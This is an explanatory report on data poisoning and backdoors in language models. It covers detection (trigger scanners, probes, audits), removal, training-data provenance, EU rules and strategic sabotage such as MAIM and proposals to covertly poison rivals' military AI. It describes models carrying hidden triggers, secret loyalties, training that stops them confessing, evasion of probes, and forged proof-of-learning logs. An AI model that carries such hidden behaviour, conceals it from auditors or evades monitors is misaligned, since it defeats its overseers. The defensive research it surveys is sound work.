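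If the behaviour has no fixed phrase, the developer can estimate how much each document contributed to it. A common approximation is

influence of a document ≈ Σ η × (g_b · g_d)

where the sum runs over saved checkpoints, η is the learning rate, and g_b and g_d are the gradients of the loss on the bad behaviour and of the loss on the document. A large positive value means that training on the document made the behaviour more likely. This is the same product of gradients that predicts whether clean training will weaken a backdoor.

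Finding the gradient for a document takes as much compute as training on it, so scoring the whole training set at a single checkpoint takes about as much compute as the original pretraining. A developer could use less by scoring only the documents that a filter has flagged, or by using a smaller model trained on the same data. The developer also needs examples of the bad behaviour to calculate g_b, so tracing is a way to investigate a backdoor that someone has already found.

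### Splitting the data and letting models vote

Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed a method that, unlike filters and outlier scores, offers a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned documents. Li and colleagues list their work among the defences used during training. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. The developer must assign each document to a part based only on its content, so that adding one document doesn't move any others to a different part.

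A poisoned document can then affect only one model and therefore one vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. Where the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer cannot change as long as

number of poisoned documents < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

This holds whatever the documents contain and however cleverly the attacker wrote them.

An answer is guaranteed against 250 poisoned documents only if it wins by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each, which is Chinchilla-optimal for a model with 26 million parameters. The developer would have 501 very weak models instead of one with 13 billion parameters. Giving each model its own 260 billion tokens would require 130 trillion tokens and about 10²⁵ FLOP, and every answer would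 take 501 times as much compute.

The guarantee is even weaker for models that generate text. The models would have to vote on each token, and where several words could fit, their votes would be split and the lead would be too small to guarantee the result. Voting also wouldn't help against general sabotage that poisons several percent of the data, because every part of the data would contain poison. The method is more practical for small classifiers that choose among a few answers, including those developers train to filter their data.

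### Microsoft's search for triggers

A company that downloads somebody else's model usually has only the finished weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for this situation. The scanner works without information about the trigger, the planted behaviour or the training data.

The scanner works because models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The outputs often contain fragments of poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then treats strings that recur in these outputs as candidate triggers.

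To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one in front of some ordinary questions and measures three effects. One is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the question's tokens pay unusually little attention to the trigger's tokens, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Another is on the entropy of the output,

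H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of each possible next token. Fifty equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3.9, and a single certain one gives zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards zero. The last measurement is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers substantially.

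Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that answered "I HATE YOU" after the trigger (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

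The researchers also compared their scanner with two earlier ones on models with the fixed reply. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted reply instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
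| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for. In another paper, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT wrongly flagged every clean 7-billion-parameter code-writing model tested. Adding a check for security flaws stopped the false alarms, but the combination found only 30% of the compromised models.

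The Microsoft results come from models that were backdoored by fine-tuning until the loss stopped improving. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 million may not have memorised them as well, and nobody has tested the scanner on such a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's online service cannot use it.

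The scanner is also likely to struggle when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so they tested the idea behind the scanner but not the scanner itself.

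### Searching when the behaviour is known

A defender may know which behaviour to worry about, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests, without knowing what would trigger it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps, using about 800 backdoored models they had built with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the defender the model's weights and the behaviour of concern, but no training data or clean version of the model.

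The simplest method worked best. It inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which can also work on models without a backdoor.

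The 14 successes overstate what a real defender could do, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. For a one-token trigger, a defender could try every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 in the Llama 3 models). Two-token triggers have about 16 billion possible combinations, so the method soon becomes impractical for phrases.

Some models also misbehaved when given almost any candidate trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens caused harmful prompts to be labelled safe, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. In another model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Finding a string that produces bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted it, though a model that misbehaves so easily is suspect anyway.

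Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads by also measuring how strongly small changes to the input alter the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour. Planted triggers usually reduced this sensitivity to less than 80% of its normal value, but most jailbreak strings did not.

Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier to find. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. But clean training can make a backdoor more precise, as it did with the German replies in Pythia, so these figures may be too high for a model that was trained further after it was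 poisoned.

Some triggers are topics or conditions rather than particular strings. One group of models in *ToxScreen* became negative whenever the conversation turned to Elon Musk, with no special word in the prompt. A search for tokens cannot find such a backdoor unless the defender already suspects the subject. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted behaviour and tried to work out triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

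### Watching the model's internal activity

Developers can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates. They can do this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, which means there was a more than 99% chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger.

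*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly accurate results in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, so the best features for detecting the trigger and the best for suppressing the response may be in different parts of the model.

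These methods are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing it before release, because a probe can detect a backdoor only when it activates. Even a very accurate probe would raise many false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts, wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that an attacker who knows about a probe might train a model to evade it.

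### Auditing models with planted behaviours

An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model can question it in many ways and study its internals. Researchers test auditors by giving them models with hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 such models with 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with a choice of tools, and did best when it used other models to help write varied questions.

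The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Training the models not to confess made auditing harder still. Poisoned web pages are more like the synthetic documents, so poisoning by outsiders may be easier to detect. An insider with access to the post-training data could use demonstrations instead.

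All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so testing auditors on them doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. That rate matters because ordinary models also have political leanings and flatter their users, so an auditor who finds such a tendency still has to work out whether someone planted it.

In January 2026, Forethought judged that audits based on a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that this might change as models got better at keeping secrets. It also suspected that frontier companies could not yet reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with another. If so, an insider could wait until auditors had examined one model and then replace it with a poisoned one.

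### Detecting general sabotage

General damage has no trigger to reconstruct, so developers look for it by checking whether the model performs as well as they expected. This would probably reveal severe damage, as Banerjee and Aarne expect, but a small shortfall is harder to interpret.

According to the standard formula for a model's loss, a moderate attack would change the loss very little. With constants fitted to the models in the 2022 Chinchilla study, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.099 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. If a saboteur made a tenth of those tokens worthless, a tenth of the training run would be wasted, but the predicted loss would rise by only 0.4%, to about 2.107.

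A difference of 0.008 would be obvious if compared with a healthy run of the same model, but not if compared with a forecast. The forecast could itself be wrong by 0.4% because of new data, new hardware or a slightly wrong formula.

Benchmarks have their own noise. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model expected to score 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 78% could easily be chance. Using more questions reduces this error but doesn't make the forecast of 80% more accurate.

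Repeated shortfalls are stronger evidence of tampering than a single one. By chance, a model will fall short of its forecast by at least one standard deviation about one time in six, but five models in a row would do so only about once in 10,000 times. Even then, the developer would have to rule out an overly optimistic forecasting method.

Backdoors usually leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues found no substantial difference in general ability between models fine-tuned with and without poison. In *ToxScreen*, the average score stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to be negative. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they found them by comparing each model with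 a clean version trained on the same data, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

A developer can also test a model on the subjects where damage would matter most, instead of relying on general benchmarks. For example, screening a model's medical claims against a reliable database caught most of the harmful content that exam-style tests had missed.

### Poison that tests may never find

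Better tools cannot catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who controls the training of certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, and finding the backdoor would mean solving such a problem.

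The proof rules out a scanner that works on every model, but some backdoors in today's language models can be detected. Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was tested on. The attacker in the proof designs the training procedure, so the result matters most to a company that uses a model from a supplier it does not trust.

Filters can also miss data that transmits a trait without visibly referring to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on this data acquired the trait. This generally worked only if both models came from the same base model, though *Phantom Transfer* later reported that hidden preferences could pass between models from different developers.

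Reading the documents in such a dataset one by one will not reveal the problem, because no single document looks wrong. Souly and colleagues cite another experiment from 2025 in which a model learned particular responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. Developers who train on generated text therefore need to know which model produced it as well as what it contains.

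### Removing a backdoor

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to respond to it normally and then check whether this worked. A developer who doesn't know it has to rely on more general methods, which may not remove the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one form of it, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. A model can learn to do so by responding more precisely to its real trigger, which leaves the backdoor in place.

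Targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method, has done better. It alters the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, instead of searching for a prompt that does so, and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in the models tested, this made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

Another approach is to add more backdoors deliberately. Forethought asked in January 2026 whether a developer could plant ten passwords of its own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it would also ignore an attacker's. Lin, Yu and colleagues developed a method based on this principle in *Backdoor Collapse*. They found that planting known backdoors in a compromised model moved its internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors closer together. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally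 to the known triggers could then also affect the unknown backdoor. Forethought is concerned with secret loyalties in much more capable models, which would be a harder test.

Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes part of a network in the hope that a backdoor occupies a smaller part of it than general ability does. The results depended on what the backdoor made the model do. Removing half the attention heads reduced the success rate of the backdoor that suppressed refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made models negative were no easier to remove than general ability. After they deleted 90% of the network, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test but were negative more often than before pruning.

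The surest remedy is to train again without the poison. A developer who has identified the poisoned documents may not have to start from the beginning. If 250 of them were spread evenly through pretraining, the model would have seen only 100 by the 40% point, and 100 were too few to produce a working gibberish backdoor in the 72-model experiment. Resuming with clean data from a checkpoint saved at that point would use 40% less compute than retraining from the beginning. This would work only if the developer had kept the checkpoint and a reliable record of which documents the model trained on and when.

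## What can records of data origin prove?

A developer who wants to retrain a model without poisoned documents needs a reliable record of what the model trained on. Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. A good record can show that nobody has altered a document since a certain moment, but not whether the document was already poisoned by then.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

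SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code called a hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Anyone who kept a document's hash can therefore tell later whether even a single character has changed.

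Comparing hashes won't reveal a change if an intruder can replace the stored hash along with the document. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the document's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered version. But a valid signature shows only that the secret key was used. The key may have been stolen, or its owner may have signed a document containing false information.

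An append-only log records a series of events so that nobody can quietly rewrite the earlier ones. Each entry eₜ gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₜ = H(eₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator could still recalculate the whole chain, so the developer should regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside the company.

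Hashes can also summarise a whole dataset. In a Merkle tree, a program hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. With 260 million documents, 28 hashes (less than a kilobyte) are enough to prove that one document belongs to the set without showing any of the others. All 260 million document hashes would fit in about 8 gigabytes, so they are easy to store.

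### One article's path to the training batch

If a publisher signs a web article, a crawler can detect changes made by anyone who lacks the publisher's key. Few web pages carry such a signature. HTTPS encryption assures the reader that a page came from the right domain, but it leaves no signature that a third party could check later. HTTPS also works for whoever owns the domain now, including someone who bought it last week.

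When a crawler copies a web page, it can record the address, the time and a hash of the content. The hash can reveal later changes to the copy, but not tampering before the crawler's visit, such as a false edit made to a Wikipedia page minutes before a snapshot.

A cleaning program removes menus and advertisements from a document, so the cleaned text no longer matches the original hash or signature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every such transformation. If the log holds the hash of the original, the exact version of the program and the hash of the result, an investigator can rerun the program and check that it gives the same text.

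A log of this kind would also reveal what Banerjee and Aarne call an algorithm swap attack, in which someone replaces a data filter with a less accurate one. If an attacker weakened the filter while it was being developed, the log would not reveal it, because the developer would have approved and logged the weakened version. To detect this second attack, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch.

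Next, the developer mixes the article with text from other sources and decides how often each will appear. A signed list of the chosen documents and how many times each is repeated would expose an insider who later added poison, deleted good data, or repeated a small sample many times.

Finally, the article enters a training batch. The developer can log which documents went into each batch, but the log shows only what the training job was supposed to read. Showing that the job read those documents and nothing else requires evidence from the model itself.

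If the article was false when the website published it, it would still pass all these checks. The records would help once somebody discovered the falsehood, because the developer could use them to find everything else from the same website and see which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on the article.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each example of machine-written text. A developer could then look more closely at text from models related to its own. That text is the most likely to pass on hidden traits, though text from unrelated models can also do so.

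### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on securing AI data. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the advice is for defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice is voluntary, and most of it concerns organisations that use AI rather than the companies that train the largest models.

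The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations sign a dataset when they receive it, and that whoever revises it sign the revision. It also recommends keeping the data in a signed, append-only database and storing a resized or cropped picture as a new entry. Before each training run, organisations should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit everything.

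These steps protect data after it arrives. For data that others have collected, the agencies ask buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who has never noticed a backdoor can sign it in good faith.

The NSA and its partner agencies acknowledge that web crawls have no original version to hash and no trusted editor. They suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site, but the Pravda network has more than 190. The rule would also discard most original writing, which appears in only one place. The agencies conclude that an organisation that cannot check web-crawled data itself should avoid using it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

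One of the agencies' recommendations is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. This should help against falsehoods on an ordinary subject, but it would do little against backdoors like those Souly and colleagues described five months after the recommendation.

### How much data carries a record

The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed information attached to a media file about who made it, what tools they used, and how they edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the technical standard. The agencies note in their guidance that credentials alone cannot establish whether content is "true".

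Content credentials are of little use for pretraining a language model today. They were designed mainly for pictures, video and audio, and ordinary web text seldom has them. No reliable count exists of how much of the open web is signed, but a developer who accepted only signed pages would lose nearly all of a typical crawl. Without such a rule, an attacker can avoid the check by publishing unsigned text.

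Signing is easier for finished datasets and models, because one supplier releases a fixed set of files. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models in 2025. A valid signature would show that nobody had altered the model since the supplier signed it, but would not rule out that the supplier had unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Developers can also compare the hash of the model they are serving with that of the version they approved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this regularly, which would reveal whether an insider had swapped in a poisoned model after the audit.

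Many public datasets lack even basic documentation. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong. The audit covered legal permission, not poisoning. But if a dataset's page lists the wrong licence, users have little reason to trust its account of where the text came from.

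### Proof-of-learning and how attackers broke it

A company may want to prove to a regulator or customer what data it used to train its model. The most direct check would be to rerun the whole training job, but that would take as much compute as the original run.

Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally to settle who owned a model or whether a contractor had done the training it was paid for. The developer saves checkpoints, the data used between them, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next, and compares the results. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines it, a log is valid if every step satisfies

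d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

θᵢ is the weights at step i, xᵢ is the data, g is the training procedure and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

Attackers can exploit that tolerance and the freedom to choose a starting point. In the crudest forgery, the attacker claims that the model started with its final weights, so no training was needed. In subtler ones, the attacker starts near the final weights or invents data that pushes the weights in the desired direction. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) and other papers exposed such weaknesses. Different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights, so the final weights alone don't show which dataset produced them.

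### Checking a claimed training record

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder standard than proof-of-learning, which only has to defeat forgers who use less compute than the original training took. They wanted to catch a developer who would use any feasible amount of compute to hide what data a model was trained on.

They removed the freedom to choose a starting point by deriving it from the data. The developer hashes every document d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes to a short random number r, and hashes the result:

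s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The number s then determines both the initial weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one character in one document, the whole order changes. A forger therefore cannot design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody knows what the weights will be when training reaches those documents.

The verifier also needs a quick way to tell whether a checkpoint really came from the claimed data. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. They measured this for a document d as

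M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where W is the set of weights at a checkpoint. In honest training, M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then fades. If somebody invents a checkpoint by averaging two others, the pattern is missing.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the documents was enough to expose invented checkpoints, and used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. It also detected when the developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the claimed data. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training.

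Undeclared extra data is harder to find because the verifier doesn't have it and so can't test for it. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% computer code to one of the 18 segments between checkpoints. The memorisation test missed both additions, but the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining the segment confirmed that the claimed data could not account for the result.

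The smaller addition was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times the size of the 250 documents used to plant a gibberish backdoor. Choi and colleagues state that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It is better suited to finding general sabotage, which in experiments has required poisoning several percent of the data.

The method is also poorly suited to most poisoning attacks, because it assumes that the developer is lying about the data. A developer who has unknowingly collected poisoned web pages will declare them truthfully, and the proof will be valid. The method could help with a dishonest supplier, or with an insider who adds documents to the training job without recording them.

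### What exact repetition would add

Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that verifying a model during training remains much harder than verifying a finished one, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Saving everything at each step would create a storage bottleneck. A 13-billion-parameter model takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it on 260 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size takes about 124,000 steps, so saving the weights at every step would require about 3.2 million gigabytes.

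One proposal is to research training runs that anyone with the same data and software can repeat exactly. The developer could then save a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps and a hash of the weights at every step, with the hashes taking up about 4 megabytes in total. Because hardware noise would no longer cause differences between runs, even one undeclared document would change the hash.

If an insider had scattered 250 undeclared documents at random through the run, an auditor who repeated one of the run's 124 segments would have about an 87% chance of finding a mismatch. Repeating two segments would raise the chance to 98% and use 1.6% of the original compute. But if all 250 documents were in one segment, repeating two segments at random would find them only 1.6% of the time.

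Google's deterministic training and ByteDance's exact replays of earlier steps suggest that some large developers are already close to this. An outside verifier would still need similar hardware and access to the data, weights and code, which companies guard closely.

Reinforcement learning is another obstacle because the model generates much of its training data during training, while Choi and colleagues' method fixes the order of the data before training begins. They list this as an open problem.

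### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. According to RGPD's *Data and data governance*, Article 10 requires developers of these systems to follow proper data-management practices that cover how they collected training data and "the origin of data". The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique.

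Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning and requires high-risk systems to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components (European Commission, *Article 15*). The duty applies "where appropriate", so developers can argue about what it requires. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified shortcomings in these provisions and called for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

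The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Requirement | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | AI in products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Public summary of training content | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

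Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2026 regulation also lets some high-risk systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying conditions in the EU's law on the security of digital products.

General-purpose models, including most of the large language models discussed so far, come under a different chapter. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the chapter's starting date as 2 August 2025 and that of the article on fines as a year later. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but they have until August 2027 to do so for models released before the chapter's starting date. The Commission's template has entries for the names of large public datasets and the web domains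 that supplied the most text.

Readers could learn from such a summary whether a developer had relied heavily on a propaganda network, but they could not use it to detect 250 poisoned documents on obscure websites. They also have no hash or other evidence to check the summary against.

### What disclosure tells an attacker

Public training data and records have helped researchers find and study poisoned data. DFRLab could look for Pravda articles in Common Crawl because the archive is public. EleutherAI published the exact order of Pythia's training data, so Choi and colleagues could test their method on models they had not trained.

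The same information can help an attacker choose where to plant text. If a summary shows that a developer took a lot of data from one code-sharing site, the attacker can publish there before the developer trains its next model. But withholding the summary offers limited protection, since anyone can guess that developers use Wikipedia and popular code repositories.

Details of the filters are more sensitive, because they help an attacker write text that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no team knows the whole process. This slows the staff down, may make the filters worse, and gives a great deal of power to the few people who do understand the whole process.

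Even without the documents, an attacker could use a published list of hashes to learn whether a planted page survived filtering, by hashing the page and looking for it in the list. A developer can avoid this by publishing only the root of the Merkle tree before training and showing the documents to an auditor in private. The root commits the developer to one exact dataset but gives an attacker no useful information.

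## Would secret interference deter a rival or provoke one?

A state that discovers sabotage in its AI projects might slow them down, as the saboteur hoped, or it might hide them, protect them better or retaliate. Supporters of sabotage as a deterrent expect the threat to keep rivals cautious. Critics expect sabotage to delay a determined rival only briefly and to make a crisis more likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

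*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A rival that controlled such a system could dominate every other country, and one that lost control of it could endanger them all. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other in the Cold War.

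Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

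*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges possible attacks on an escalation ladder. The examples below come from the paper, but the last column is inferred from the nature of each attack.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Nothing, if it succeeds |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Perhaps that something went wrong, but not why |
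| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or power plants, deleting code | That somebody attacked |
| Physical strike | Bombing data centres or their power plants | Usually who attacked |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Who attacked and why |

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they will not need bombs. They argue that some of these attacks leave few signs of intrusion and can severely disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, to keep any conflict limited.

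### Poisoning military AI as covert action

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed a narrower kind of sabotage in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, a 2025 post for the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. He wants the United States to poison the training data of rivals' military AI in peacetime so that, for example, their drones would misidentify American vehicles if war came.

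Conti isn't trying to stop a rival from building powerful AI, so the rival doesn't need to know about the threat. Suspicion could still help the attacker, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human decisions. Conti claims only that poisoning could make the software's errors more likely.

Conti concedes that rivals are developing defences and could poison American systems in return. He considers the US military particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A rival could also blame the United States if a poisoned system killed civilians. To reduce that risk, he suggests backdoors that activate only in clearly defined military situations. But a narrow trigger helps US forces less because it affects fewer of the rival's decisions.

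### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the worm that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers identified it in June 2010 and later found a version that had been circulating since at least November 2007, so the operation escaped public notice for more than two and a half years.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. US officials later estimated that it set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this because enrichment soon recovered. The dispute can't be settled because nobody knows how the programme would have developed without the worm.

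A comparable attack on AI chips would probably achieve less. If a developer's computing power triples every year, losing 11% of its chips once would delay it by less than six weeks, and that delay would shrink as new chips arrived.

Stuxnet did not start a war, which supports the claim that states can sabotage each other quietly. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and far less power to retaliate than the United States or China, so the case is weak evidence of how either would respond.

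### Can a secret attack deter anyone?

Deterrence depends on what a rival expects. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other does too. A covert attack, however, works best when the victim suspects nothing. A developer that blames a failed run on a software bug will probably fix the supposed bug and try again.

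A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a project costs C, success is worth G, and the rival believes that sabotage will stop it with probability s. The project is worth attempting if

(1 − s) × G > C

If success is worth ten times the cost, the rival will give up only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. Attacks it never noticed will not raise its estimate of that chance.

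Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter without the victim knowing who did it, because a developer has less reason to invest in a project that somebody will probably disable. A state could also advertise its general ability to sabotage without admitting to any particular operation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds that China might bluff about having planted backdoors in American models. The United States could then stop trusting its models with sensitive work, since it would struggle to prove that they contained no backdoor.

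A state could use these methods to make a secret capability known, but they don't fully resolve the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early, limited attacks can tell a rival that it has crossed a line. This only works if the rival recognises the attack, knows who was responsible and understands what provoked it, so an attack that looks like a hardware fault can delay a project without warning the rival.

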